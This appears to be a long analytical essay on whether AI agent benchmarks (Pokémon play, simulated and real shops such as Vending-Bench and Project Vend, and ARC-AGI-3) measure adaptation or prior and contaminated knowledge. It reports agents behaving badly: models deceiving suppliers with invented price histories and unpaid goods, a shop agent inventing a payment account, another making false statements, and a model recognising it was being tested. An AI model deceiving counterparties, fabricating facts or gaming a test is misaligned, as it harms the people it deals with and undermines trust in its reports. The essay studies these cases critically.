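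Ashok and colleagues found that the model often failed because it misjudged where things were on the screen, didn't line up with them, or acted at the wrong moment. Some failures also came from not knowing a game's rules. A coding agent first classified the failures and the researchers checked only some of its work, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate. But a model that can't reliably walk up to a character and start a conversation will struggle in any Pokémon game, however well it knows the plot. The agents that ate rotten food in *NetHack* similarly failed despite knowing what to do.

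Ashok and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that even frontier models can't play through complex games without harnesses that people have tailored to them. The proprietary models they tested on the short tasks were Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all smaller models in their makers' ranges. Anthropic had already reported that Fable 5 finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone, and qingze's run supports at least the claim that it finished the game.

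### The missing comparison

To test whether knowledge of the route made the successful playthroughs possible, someone would have to take an agent that can finish an official game and run it on a fan-made one with the same harness. If Fable 5 finished *Brown* in about as many turns as *FireRed*, its knowledge of the official route would seem helpful but not necessary, whereas stalling after a badge or two would suggest that it needed that knowledge. Neither the quiz nor the stalled run in *Red* shows which is true.

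qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, set up something close to this comparison, running Fable 5 for 2,000 turns in the same harness on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game released in January 2026. It is the right kind of experiment, but one run per game can't separate the effect of knowledge from luck or from differences in how hard the games are. Two thousand turns also cover only the early part of a game, since the *FireRed* run had reached just the road after the first gym by then.

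Repeated runs on several fan-made games would be more convincing, along with the time each game takes people who know the series but not that game. Without the human times, a slow run in *Brown* might only mean that *Brown* is a long game.

### Playing with the guide open

The official games are a poor test of adaptation. In *Red*, guards block the way into Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A new player has to discover this by exploring and talking to people, but GPT-5 can state it before the game begins. If it then walks straight to the vending machine, it has carried out a known plan, perhaps skilfully, but has given no evidence that it could have found the machine by itself.

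The opposing view is that prior knowledge should count because the agent still finished the game. A person can also finish it with a guide open, and for most purposes finishing is what matters. Most software that an office agent encounters has a manual, and an employer would rather the agent had read it than learned every menu by trial and error. On this view, *Brown* is the odd test because the agent plays it without the kind of information that is usually available at work.

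I think the comparison with an open guide is less favourable to the official games than it first seems.

A person with a guide reads it during play, and can do the same with the guide to a game released yesterday. A model that recalls a walkthrough from training has shown only that it can use documents it trained on. An office agent also needs to follow manuals for software released after its training ended, and a playthrough of *Pokémon Red* doesn't test that.

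Researchers could easily test this with a fan-made game by giving the agent a walkthrough of *Brown* and comparing its progress with and without it. The quiz suggests that this walkthrough, unlike the NetHack Wiki, would be mostly new to the model, so it would supply most of the missing route. An agent that did well only with the walkthrough would be poor at exploring but useful wherever good documentation exists. An agent that did badly even with the walkthrough would have a problem with perception, memory or following instructions.

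The closest existing result is discouraging, though it comes from a weaker kind of guide. Ashok and colleagues used software to explore the first game in each series, had Gemma 4 31B write advice based on what the software found, and gave the model this advice during the short tasks. Average completion rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. It rose from 72% to 88% in *Bomberman Pocket* but fell by about a sixth in *Crystal*, where the advice came from *Red*. That fall is roughly three tasks out of fifty, so it may be due to chance. The advice was also mostly about menus and controls. A walkthrough by a person who had finished the game would contain much more of the information an agent in *Brown* lacks, such as the fact that the professor lives in the next town.

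## Running a shop: business knowledge in simulation and in real stores

Running a small shop is at least as well documented as *Pokémon Red*. Textbooks explain profit margins and stock control, trade magazines report what sells in which season, and language models have very probably been trained on a good deal of both. But even a well-read shopkeeper has to find out which local wholesaler delivers late and what the people in one building like to drink, because no textbook covers that.

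### How the simulated business works

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

The agent starts with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a search engine to find wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply using real information about that company. Orders arrive after a few days. The agent then tells a second program, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history but can keep notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's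 cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

A formula simulates the customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, the number of sales to expect at that price, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price changes. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds random noise. The agent sees none of these numbers and learns only what sold.

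Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and scores the agent on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Its world is also less cooperative, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

### What a good run needs

| What the agent has to do | What this mostly draws on |
|---|---|
| Charge more for goods than they cost | domain knowledge |
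| Expect sales to change with the season | domain knowledge |
| Compare quotes and bargain | domain knowledge |
| Find a supplier that is cheap and honest | facts found during the run |
| Learn which products sell from this machine | facts found during the run |
| Remember which orders are still on their way | staying coherent |
| Keep to a workable plan for thousands of steps | staying coherent |

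Some tasks draw on more than one of these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human player in the study missed. It may have discovered this in its sales records, or it may have already expected it and used the records to confirm it.

Backlund and Petersson set out to measure only the last item, which they call long-term coherence. They reasoned that each step in running a vending machine is very simple, so an agent that fails over a long run must be failing at coherence. Many of their examples fit this well. A lack of business knowledge doesn't explain the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, in which the model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, couldn't stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

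But this reasoning holds only if every model has enough business sense that differences in it don't affect the ranking, which wasn't quite true. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items and the human player sold 344, but the model finished with less money, $582 against $844. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to the model setting its prices too low. The original score therefore measured pricing as well as coherence.

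Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page gives a broader aim, to measure whether models can "stay coherent and successfully manage a simulated business". That includes business knowledge. The broader aim also suits the new version better, because dishonest suppliers make bargaining and scepticism more useful. GPT-5.1 lacked that scepticism. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it paid $2.40 for cans of soda and, in one run, sent money to a supplier that had gone out of business.

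### The leaderboard and the $63,000 estimate

The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard as of 23 September 2026 with results for three newer models, which the company published a day later in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Spread | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | 5 |
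| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 | 5 |

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, so the best result has nearly doubled in seven months. Many of the smaller differences in the table mean little. Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7, for example, is well within the variation between runs. GPT-6 Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, but less than two if they are already standard errors. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) also ran each model five times in *E-Commerce Bench*, a similar simulation of online shops, and describe five as a small sample.

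Epoch AI reports that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, and that even top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the $63,000 is an estimate by Andon Labs, not a result anyone achieved, so it can't show how far models are behind people. The only human result in the original test was $844, earned by one person who had five hours and no prior knowledge of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that in 2025 with an average of $2,218, although its worst run ended at $476 without a sale.

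A high balance also doesn't show that the agent traded honestly, because the score doesn't depend on how it made the money. All three of the newer models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. This saves money in the simulation, but a real shop that did it would lose its suppliers and might end up in court.

### Beginners who outsell the models

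*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with measured human results. The agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from the supplier, who ships it. Each agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products and act every 12 simulated hours.

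Eight models each ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes, for 48 runs in total. ReAct is a minimal loop around the model, while Hermes adds code execution, memory and reusable written procedures. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan that three human participants averaged.

None of the participants had ever operated an online shop, and each played only once, over five days. Retail experience therefore can't explain their lead, and a professional merchant might have done better. Three people are too few to estimate the human average precisely, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

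The models seemed to understand margins. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and harness, they kept a larger share of their sales as profit than the humans did, but they sold much less. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had a profit margin of 46.9% on 1,929 orders, against 35.3% on 9,442 orders for the humans. Accepting a thinner margin to sell more is also a piece of business knowledge, so the models may have applied the simplest lesson about profit and neglected this subtler one.

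The records of individual runs suggest other causes. On day 104, Kimi K2.6 decided that one of its shops couldn't recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three on the assumption that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, which is false in this simulation. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days to go.

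The humans also matched their products to seasonal demand better than the models did. Shi, Tao and colleagues ranked the whole catalogue by demand in each month and checked where the shop's products fell in that ranking. The humans' average product had more demand than 56% of the catalogue in June, and more than 80% in December and January. The models improved less or less consistently, although any of them could presumably have explained that hot-water bottles sell better than electric fans in winter.

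Taking more actions wasn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct made 7,257 tool calls, close to the humans' 8,311, and finished with 40,890 yuan. A simple program that dropped unsold or disrupted products and filled the gaps from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, more than six of the 16 combinations did.

### What went wrong in real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, as described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop consisted of a fridge and an iPad checkout, and the agent was called Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* lists the agent's tools, which included web search, notes, control over prices and a way to talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop.

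Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and resisted attempts to make it misbehave, but it lost money. MarketNews' *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account, lists the main errors: Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, handed out discounts, failed to raise prices when demand was high, and gave out details of a payment account it had made up. Anthropic adds that employees had goaded it into some of the loss-making sales.

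Claude Sonnet 3.7 very likely knew that a shop should charge more than it pays. Introductory business books teach this, and an older Claude model had turned a profit in Vending-Bench. The below-cost sales and needless discounts therefore look like the knowing–doing gap that appeared in *NetHack*, except that here the agent also had to deal with customers who wanted it to make the mistake. A less damning possibility is that Claudius sometimes set a price without checking what the item had cost. More business knowledge would not fix either problem.

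Inventing a payment account was a different sort of error. The real account details were specific to the shop, so Claudius needed to ask someone for them, but it made up a plausible answer instead.

In later versions, loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) update. But Anthropic had moved to newer models, given Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and kept revising the set-up. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which The Decoder describes as an attempt to correct the naive pricing. With so many changes, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from better supervision.

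The improvement didn't carry over to every shop. In December 2025, a similar pair of agents ran a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has gone on to larger businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with $100,000 and a three-year lease. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing, while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves. Fortune (2026) notes that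 Andon Labs formally employs these workers and guarantees their pay.

Luna can state the principle that Claudius broke. It told Sherwood News that the shop buys wholesale, sells retail, and uses the margin to cover rent and running costs.

Luna's early mistakes were different. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions problems with employees' schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Scheduling depends on when particular people can work, which is purely local context. The orders are harder to classify. Nobody knows in advance what a new shop on a given street will sell, but retail guides advise starting small when demand is uncertain. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

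The OECD incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also reports that Luna made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry is AI-generated and attributes the attempted hire to system errors, so it is weak evidence about what Luna knew.

### Pricing sense is part of the job

The case for counting prior knowledge is stronger for a shop than for a game. A shop manager, like a tax lawyer, should already know some things about the job, such as that ice cream sells well in July and that a large order deserves a discount. A test that made this knowledge useless would need unfamiliar products and customers who respond to prices in unfamiliar ways, and few shop owners deal with either.

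When an agent is scored on money, there is also little risk of giving it credit for knowledge it can't use. Claudius would have gotten a point on a retail quiz for knowing that prices should exceed costs, even though this knowledge earned it no money in the shop.

This argument doesn't extend to knowledge of the test itself. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) reported a case that Andon Labs had described, in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was in a test and recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and a level of base sales.

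The memory apparently didn't help Fable 5.2, which came 12th. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. This isn't clearly negative transfer. The model's suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and refund demands, and the report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the small orders, which a cautious model might have placed anyway. Still, the case shows that we can't assume contamination always raises a score.

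### When the simulator comes from the same textbooks

The main objection to relying on these scores is that the simulators are built from textbook economics. An agent could do well by giving textbook answers, and its score would then overstate how much its knowledge would help with real customers.

Vending-Bench's demand formula shows how this could happen. On the simplest reading of Backlund and Petersson's description, before the adjustments for season, variety and noise,

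sales = base sales × (1 − elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price).

Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of 2, and the agent buys it for $1. These numbers are made up.

- At $1.50, it sells 15 cans and makes $7.50.
- At $2.00, it sells 10 cans and makes $10.
- At $2.50, it sells 5 cans and makes $7.50.

The best price here is the reference price. With an elasticity of 1 or 3, charging $2 would still earn about 89% or 96% of the maximum, respectively. An agent that charges whatever cola usually costs would therefore do well without learning anything from its sales. GPT-4o generated the reference price, presumably based on the same sort of text the agent learned cola prices from. Real customers don't get their preferences from a language model, so the agent's first guess should be further from the best price in a real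 shop.

Real sales data solves only part of the problem. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 vending machines using the sales records of 99 real ones, and checked the simulation's sales volumes and product mix against records they had held back. But they chose the price elasticities themselves and acknowledge that the simulated response to prices remains unvalidated. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty as a tension between realism and ease of evaluation, since simplifying a market removes much of what makes business hard.

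*AutoVend* also includes a direct test of what textbook answers can earn. Its baseline is a program built on the newsvendor rule, a standard result from the theory of stock control. The rule is to stock enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals

profit on a sale / (profit on a sale + loss on an unsold item).

If a sandwich earns $2 when it sells and loses $1 when it expires, the shop should stock enough to meet all demand on two days out of three. The program estimated demand from its own last 30 days of sales and tested small price changes, so it learned a little as it ran.

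It finished the 180 days with 210,970 yuan and beat all five language models except GPT-6.1 Sol, which made 309,350. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 103,040 and Kimi K3 made 91,520.

This supports the objection in one respect, because a few textbook formulas clearly help a lot in this simulation. But all five models have presumably read about the newsvendor rule, and four of them still did worse than a program that simply applied it every week. Pricing skill doesn't explain the models' results either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices for the stock it had, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of the days, while GPT-6.1 Sol made by far the largest pricing errors but earned the most money. So textbook answers do help in the simulator, but only if the agent keeps applying them, and most of these models didn't.

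A second reply is that at least the basic principles have some value in real shops too. No one wrote a formula for the customers who bought tungsten cubes there, and selling below cost still lost money, as a textbook would predict. The later profits in Project Vend also support this, although no one ran a comparable shop with an agent that lacked business knowledge, and some customers may have bought things mainly because an AI was selling them.

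The first simulator also seems to have left out much of what made these shops difficult to run. In the original Vending-Bench, customers couldn't plead for discounts on Slack, and there were no staff to schedule. Andon Labs used lessons from its real machines when it added dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries to Vending-Bench 2. These additions bring the simulation closer to real trade and probably make the score depend less on knowing the usual price of cola.

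A further experiment could measure how much an agent relies on textbook expectations by giving a few products customers who break the usual rules. For example, they might buy less when the price drops because they take a low price as a sign of poor quality. An agent that relied on what it had read would keep cutting the price, while one that paid attention to its sales would soon raise it again. The results in *AutoVend* suggest that many current agents would be slow to notice. Daily growth in assets fell between the first weeks and the last in 13 of the 15 runs, even though the agents had months of sales records by then. Shi, Li and colleagues caution that weather, holidays and stock levels changed over the same period, so the slowdown doesn't prove a failure to learn. This experiment would avoid that problem, because the designers could compare the same product on the same days with and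 without the unusual customers.

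## ARC-AGI-3: a test built to exclude acquired knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games whose designers tried to make an agent's prior reading useless. By contrast, an agent running a shop benefits from almost anything it has read about retail, and even in a fan-made Pokémon game, most of what it knows about the series still applies. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The games apply the definition of intelligence in Chollet's 2019 paper.

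### Chollet's definition

Chollet gives his idea of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills a mathematical form. He measures that efficiency over a scope of tasks, relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average. A system can be intelligent over board games and hopeless over everything else.
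- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches on a task.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system can't get just by fitting its training examples. It is zero if a program that handles the examples also handles the real task.
- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already had when it met the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it took in while learning the task.

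The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that people value more, and averages over the training sequences a system might receive. It works as a definition of efficient adaptation even though some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable property.

Chollet measures the last three quantities by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a game has 1,000 characters, and the system starts with the equivalent of 300 of those characters, its priors equal 0.3. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate this number for GPT-6 Astra or for a person. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test should hold constant.

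Priors and experience both appear in the denominator, so a system that knew more at the start must learn from less experience to count as equally intelligent. Suppose two systems reach full skill at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.5, while the second has priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 0.1. Both have an intelligence of 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 on this task. But if the number of moves is proportional to the experience a system needs, the second will finish in a fifth of the moves and seem far more intelligent to anyone who counts only moves.

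### How the games apply the definition

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model's prompt includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for formatting its reply. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

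The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of general priors that people seem to have from very early in life:

- objects hold together, persist and can collide
- shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides
- things fall, bounce and carry momentum
- some things act on purpose

ARC-AGI-3 bans numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go" from its games. It also replaces the games' names with four-character codes, because a name might hint at the goal.

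To check that the games differed from one another, the designers compared the length of a single program that solves two games with the combined length of two separate programs. They considered the games too similar if the single program was at least 50% shorter. This is a lenient standard. If each game needs a 100-line program, the pair fails only when one program of 100 lines or fewer solves both, so that the second game requires no extra code. Two games that shared 80 of their 100 lines would need a joint program of about 120 lines and would pass. The check covers only ARC-AGI-3's own games. The designers also required the games to be novel relative to published video games, but seem to have relied on their own judgement for that.

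An agent's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times the human median number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. Later levels carry more weight. An agent that matched the human figure on the first level of one in ten six-level games, and completed no other levels, would score about 0.5% overall.

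ARC-AGI-3 uses the number of actions to represent experience in Chollet's formula. The test does not count reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this means at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it. Across the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on those games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is consistent with the success rate. A model that scores 100% is therefore doing much better than the typical tester.

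### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5's official score was 0.43%, and Opus 4.7's was 0.18%.

Both models repeatedly interpreted unfamiliar games as versions of ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In another game, it recognized that movement was mirrored, which was the central rule, but kept switching its guess about the type of game between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Such guesses waste actions because the model tests rules that belong to a different game.

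This is more direct evidence of negative transfer than the agent's search in *Pokémon Brown*, because the model's own account contains the mistaken comparison. But GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize used a separate set-up that got the model to describe more explicitly what it thought was happening. A person asked to describe a strange game would also make comparisons, and GPT-5.5 may make fewer of them when it isn't asked for a description.

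ARC Prize found a more common failure, in which the models saw what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule for the whole game. Opus 4.7, for example, noticed that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce the target picture.

Success on a level could also leave a model with a wrong account of the game's rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. The mistake came from experience in the game itself, so removing everything the model had read about other games might not have prevented it.

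The official harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's indecision. OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, could see its past moves and brief notes but had to interpret the game afresh each turn. If the same thing happened to GPT-5.5, it could help explain the model's jumps from Tetris to Frogger to Pong.

### The colour code that nobody had mentioned

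The earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of puzzles with fixed examples. The solver saw a few pairs of grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. Models received the grids as digits, which ARC's displays show as colours.

When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt contained neither the code nor the name ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

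The evidence doesn't show that Gemini 3 had seen any of the private puzzles. A model could learn the colour code from the many public web pages that explain it, without practising a single puzzle, and knowing that 3 means green does little to help solve one. The more serious possibility is that developers trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize describes a simple method in which developers have a model invent and solve puzzles, keep the solutions that a program can verify, and train on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle might differ very little from something in training, even if the model had never seen that exact puzzle.

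ARC Prize believes this happened to both earlier versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Such training would give a system domain knowledge of ARC puzzles, but a private test set only protects against memory of the specific test puzzles. The training would still be contamination, because the test is meant to measure how well a system handles something unfamiliar.

ARC-AGI-3's designers responded by publishing a smaller share of the test. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models through the companies' servers, accepting a small risk of leaks. It uses the other half for its own competition.

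### From half a percent to nearly everything

At release, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In April, ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-best performer to the median and slightly raised the cap on level scores. Opus 4.6's published score then rose to 0.50%.

Language models weren't the best players at first. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network that learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Those were different games, so the scores aren't comparable, but the network made some progress by exploring, without any training on text.

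Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same semi-private games.

| Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
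| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's maker designed for it. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the conversation with a compact version when it grows too long. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July lacked this second feature and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

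OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on the two features, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including the outlet's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, because both figures come from the Standard harness. But the headline overstates the adapter's effect. The adapter contains no maps, rules or strategies, unlike the coded skills in *NetHack* or the options that Jev chose from in *Pokémon Red*. With much the same features, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so most of the gap between the two scores must come from the models themselves.

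Chollet similarly rejects harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize has shown why custom-made harnesses are a problem. It put as much human intelligence as it could into one harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Researchers at Duke University built another harness while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on others. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

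Opus 4.6 got the same kind of input with and without the harness, so its 97.1% score with the harness shows that, at least in that game, it could perceive enough to win once it had a suitable strategy. This counts against the objection that models fail because they receive the picture as text while people see it.

The 99.9% figure is probably the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. A person keeps their train of thought between moves, and so would an agent using these features at work. The Standard figure is better for comparing companies, and it shows how well a model can decide for itself what to write down. It also varies strangely with reasoning effort. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with effort set to none.

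### How much people depend on what they know

ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that models can automate a domain if their training covers it well and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. ARC Prize infers that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge, and says that human reasoning, by contrast, is "*not* bound by domain knowledge".

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested something close to the part of this claim about humans in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They gave players a simple game with no instructions, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids dangers to reach a goal. They then changed how the game looked in several ways but kept its underlying structure. In some versions, ladders didn't look like ladders. In others, players couldn't tell objects from the background, or things that behaved alike looked different.

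People solved the original game in about two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers removed enough of these cues. Making things such as ladders and fires unrecognizable slowed people much less than hiding which parts of the screen were objects and which looked alike.

If the number of actions grew in proportion to the time, people playing the disguised game would score about (1/10)² = 1% under ARC-AGI-3's formula, measured against people playing the original. The best models scored close to that in March. The comparison shows how far a human score can fall when a game no longer fits what people expect, but it doesn't show that the models had the same problem.

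Dubey and colleagues also tried a version with misleading pictures, in which harmful things looked attractive and useful things looked dangerous. Players took longer than when the pictures meant nothing, which shows that people can also suffer from negative transfer.

ARC Prize's contrast is therefore too strong if it means that people reason equally well without relevant knowledge. A weaker version still holds, because people did solve the disguised game, and they were slowed most by losing general priors about objects and appearances, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves in place. Its human testers could also rely on other knowledge. Many had presumably played video games and expected keys to move something, levels to get harder, and a new level to use rules from the last.

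No test can remove all priors, because nobody can learn from experience without some. Suppose a player presses a key three times and a block moves left each time. To expect a fourth press to do the same, the player must assume that the rules stay constant, which three presses can't prove. A designer can only choose which priors to allow and try to make sure that every player has them. ARC-AGI-3 allows priors that people have from early childhood, which makes sense for comparing machines with people. But a model has to get something equivalent to a child's sense of objects from training, along with a great deal of other knowledge that the designers can't take away.

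### What Astra's score supports

ARC Prize found that Astra, run with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In Chollet's terms, Astra needed little experience. But the score doesn't measure Astra's priors, so, as with the two imaginary systems described earlier, we can't tell from it whether Astra learns efficiently or met many similar games in training.

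Some of the evidence suggests that Astra adapted to the games. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, and Astra appeared to learn as it played. It wrote its own shorthand for tracking objects, rules and plans. When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened, steps that a model repeating a memorized solution would not need.

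Those examples come from public games, though, and ARC Prize had published step-by-step records of people playing them. People and programs had also played more than a million public games by the time of the GPT-5.5 analysis. Developers could easily repeat the training method that ARC Prize suspects they used for the earlier ARC-AGI tests, because each ARC-AGI-3 game signals exactly when a level is complete and the foundation's software can run 1,000 frames a second. They could generate thousands of new games and train a model on its successful attempts. ARC Prize tries to discount scores that come from targeting the test, but nothing it has published shows what Astra trained on.

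Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, a result that is hard to interpret. It may have done its thinking in its visible replies, since the run cost $23,457, more than any other with the adapter. That cost makes it unlikely that Astra needed little thinking because it already had good habits for such games.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different suspicion, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. This explanation seems weak for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and its policy is to give every model the same short prompt.

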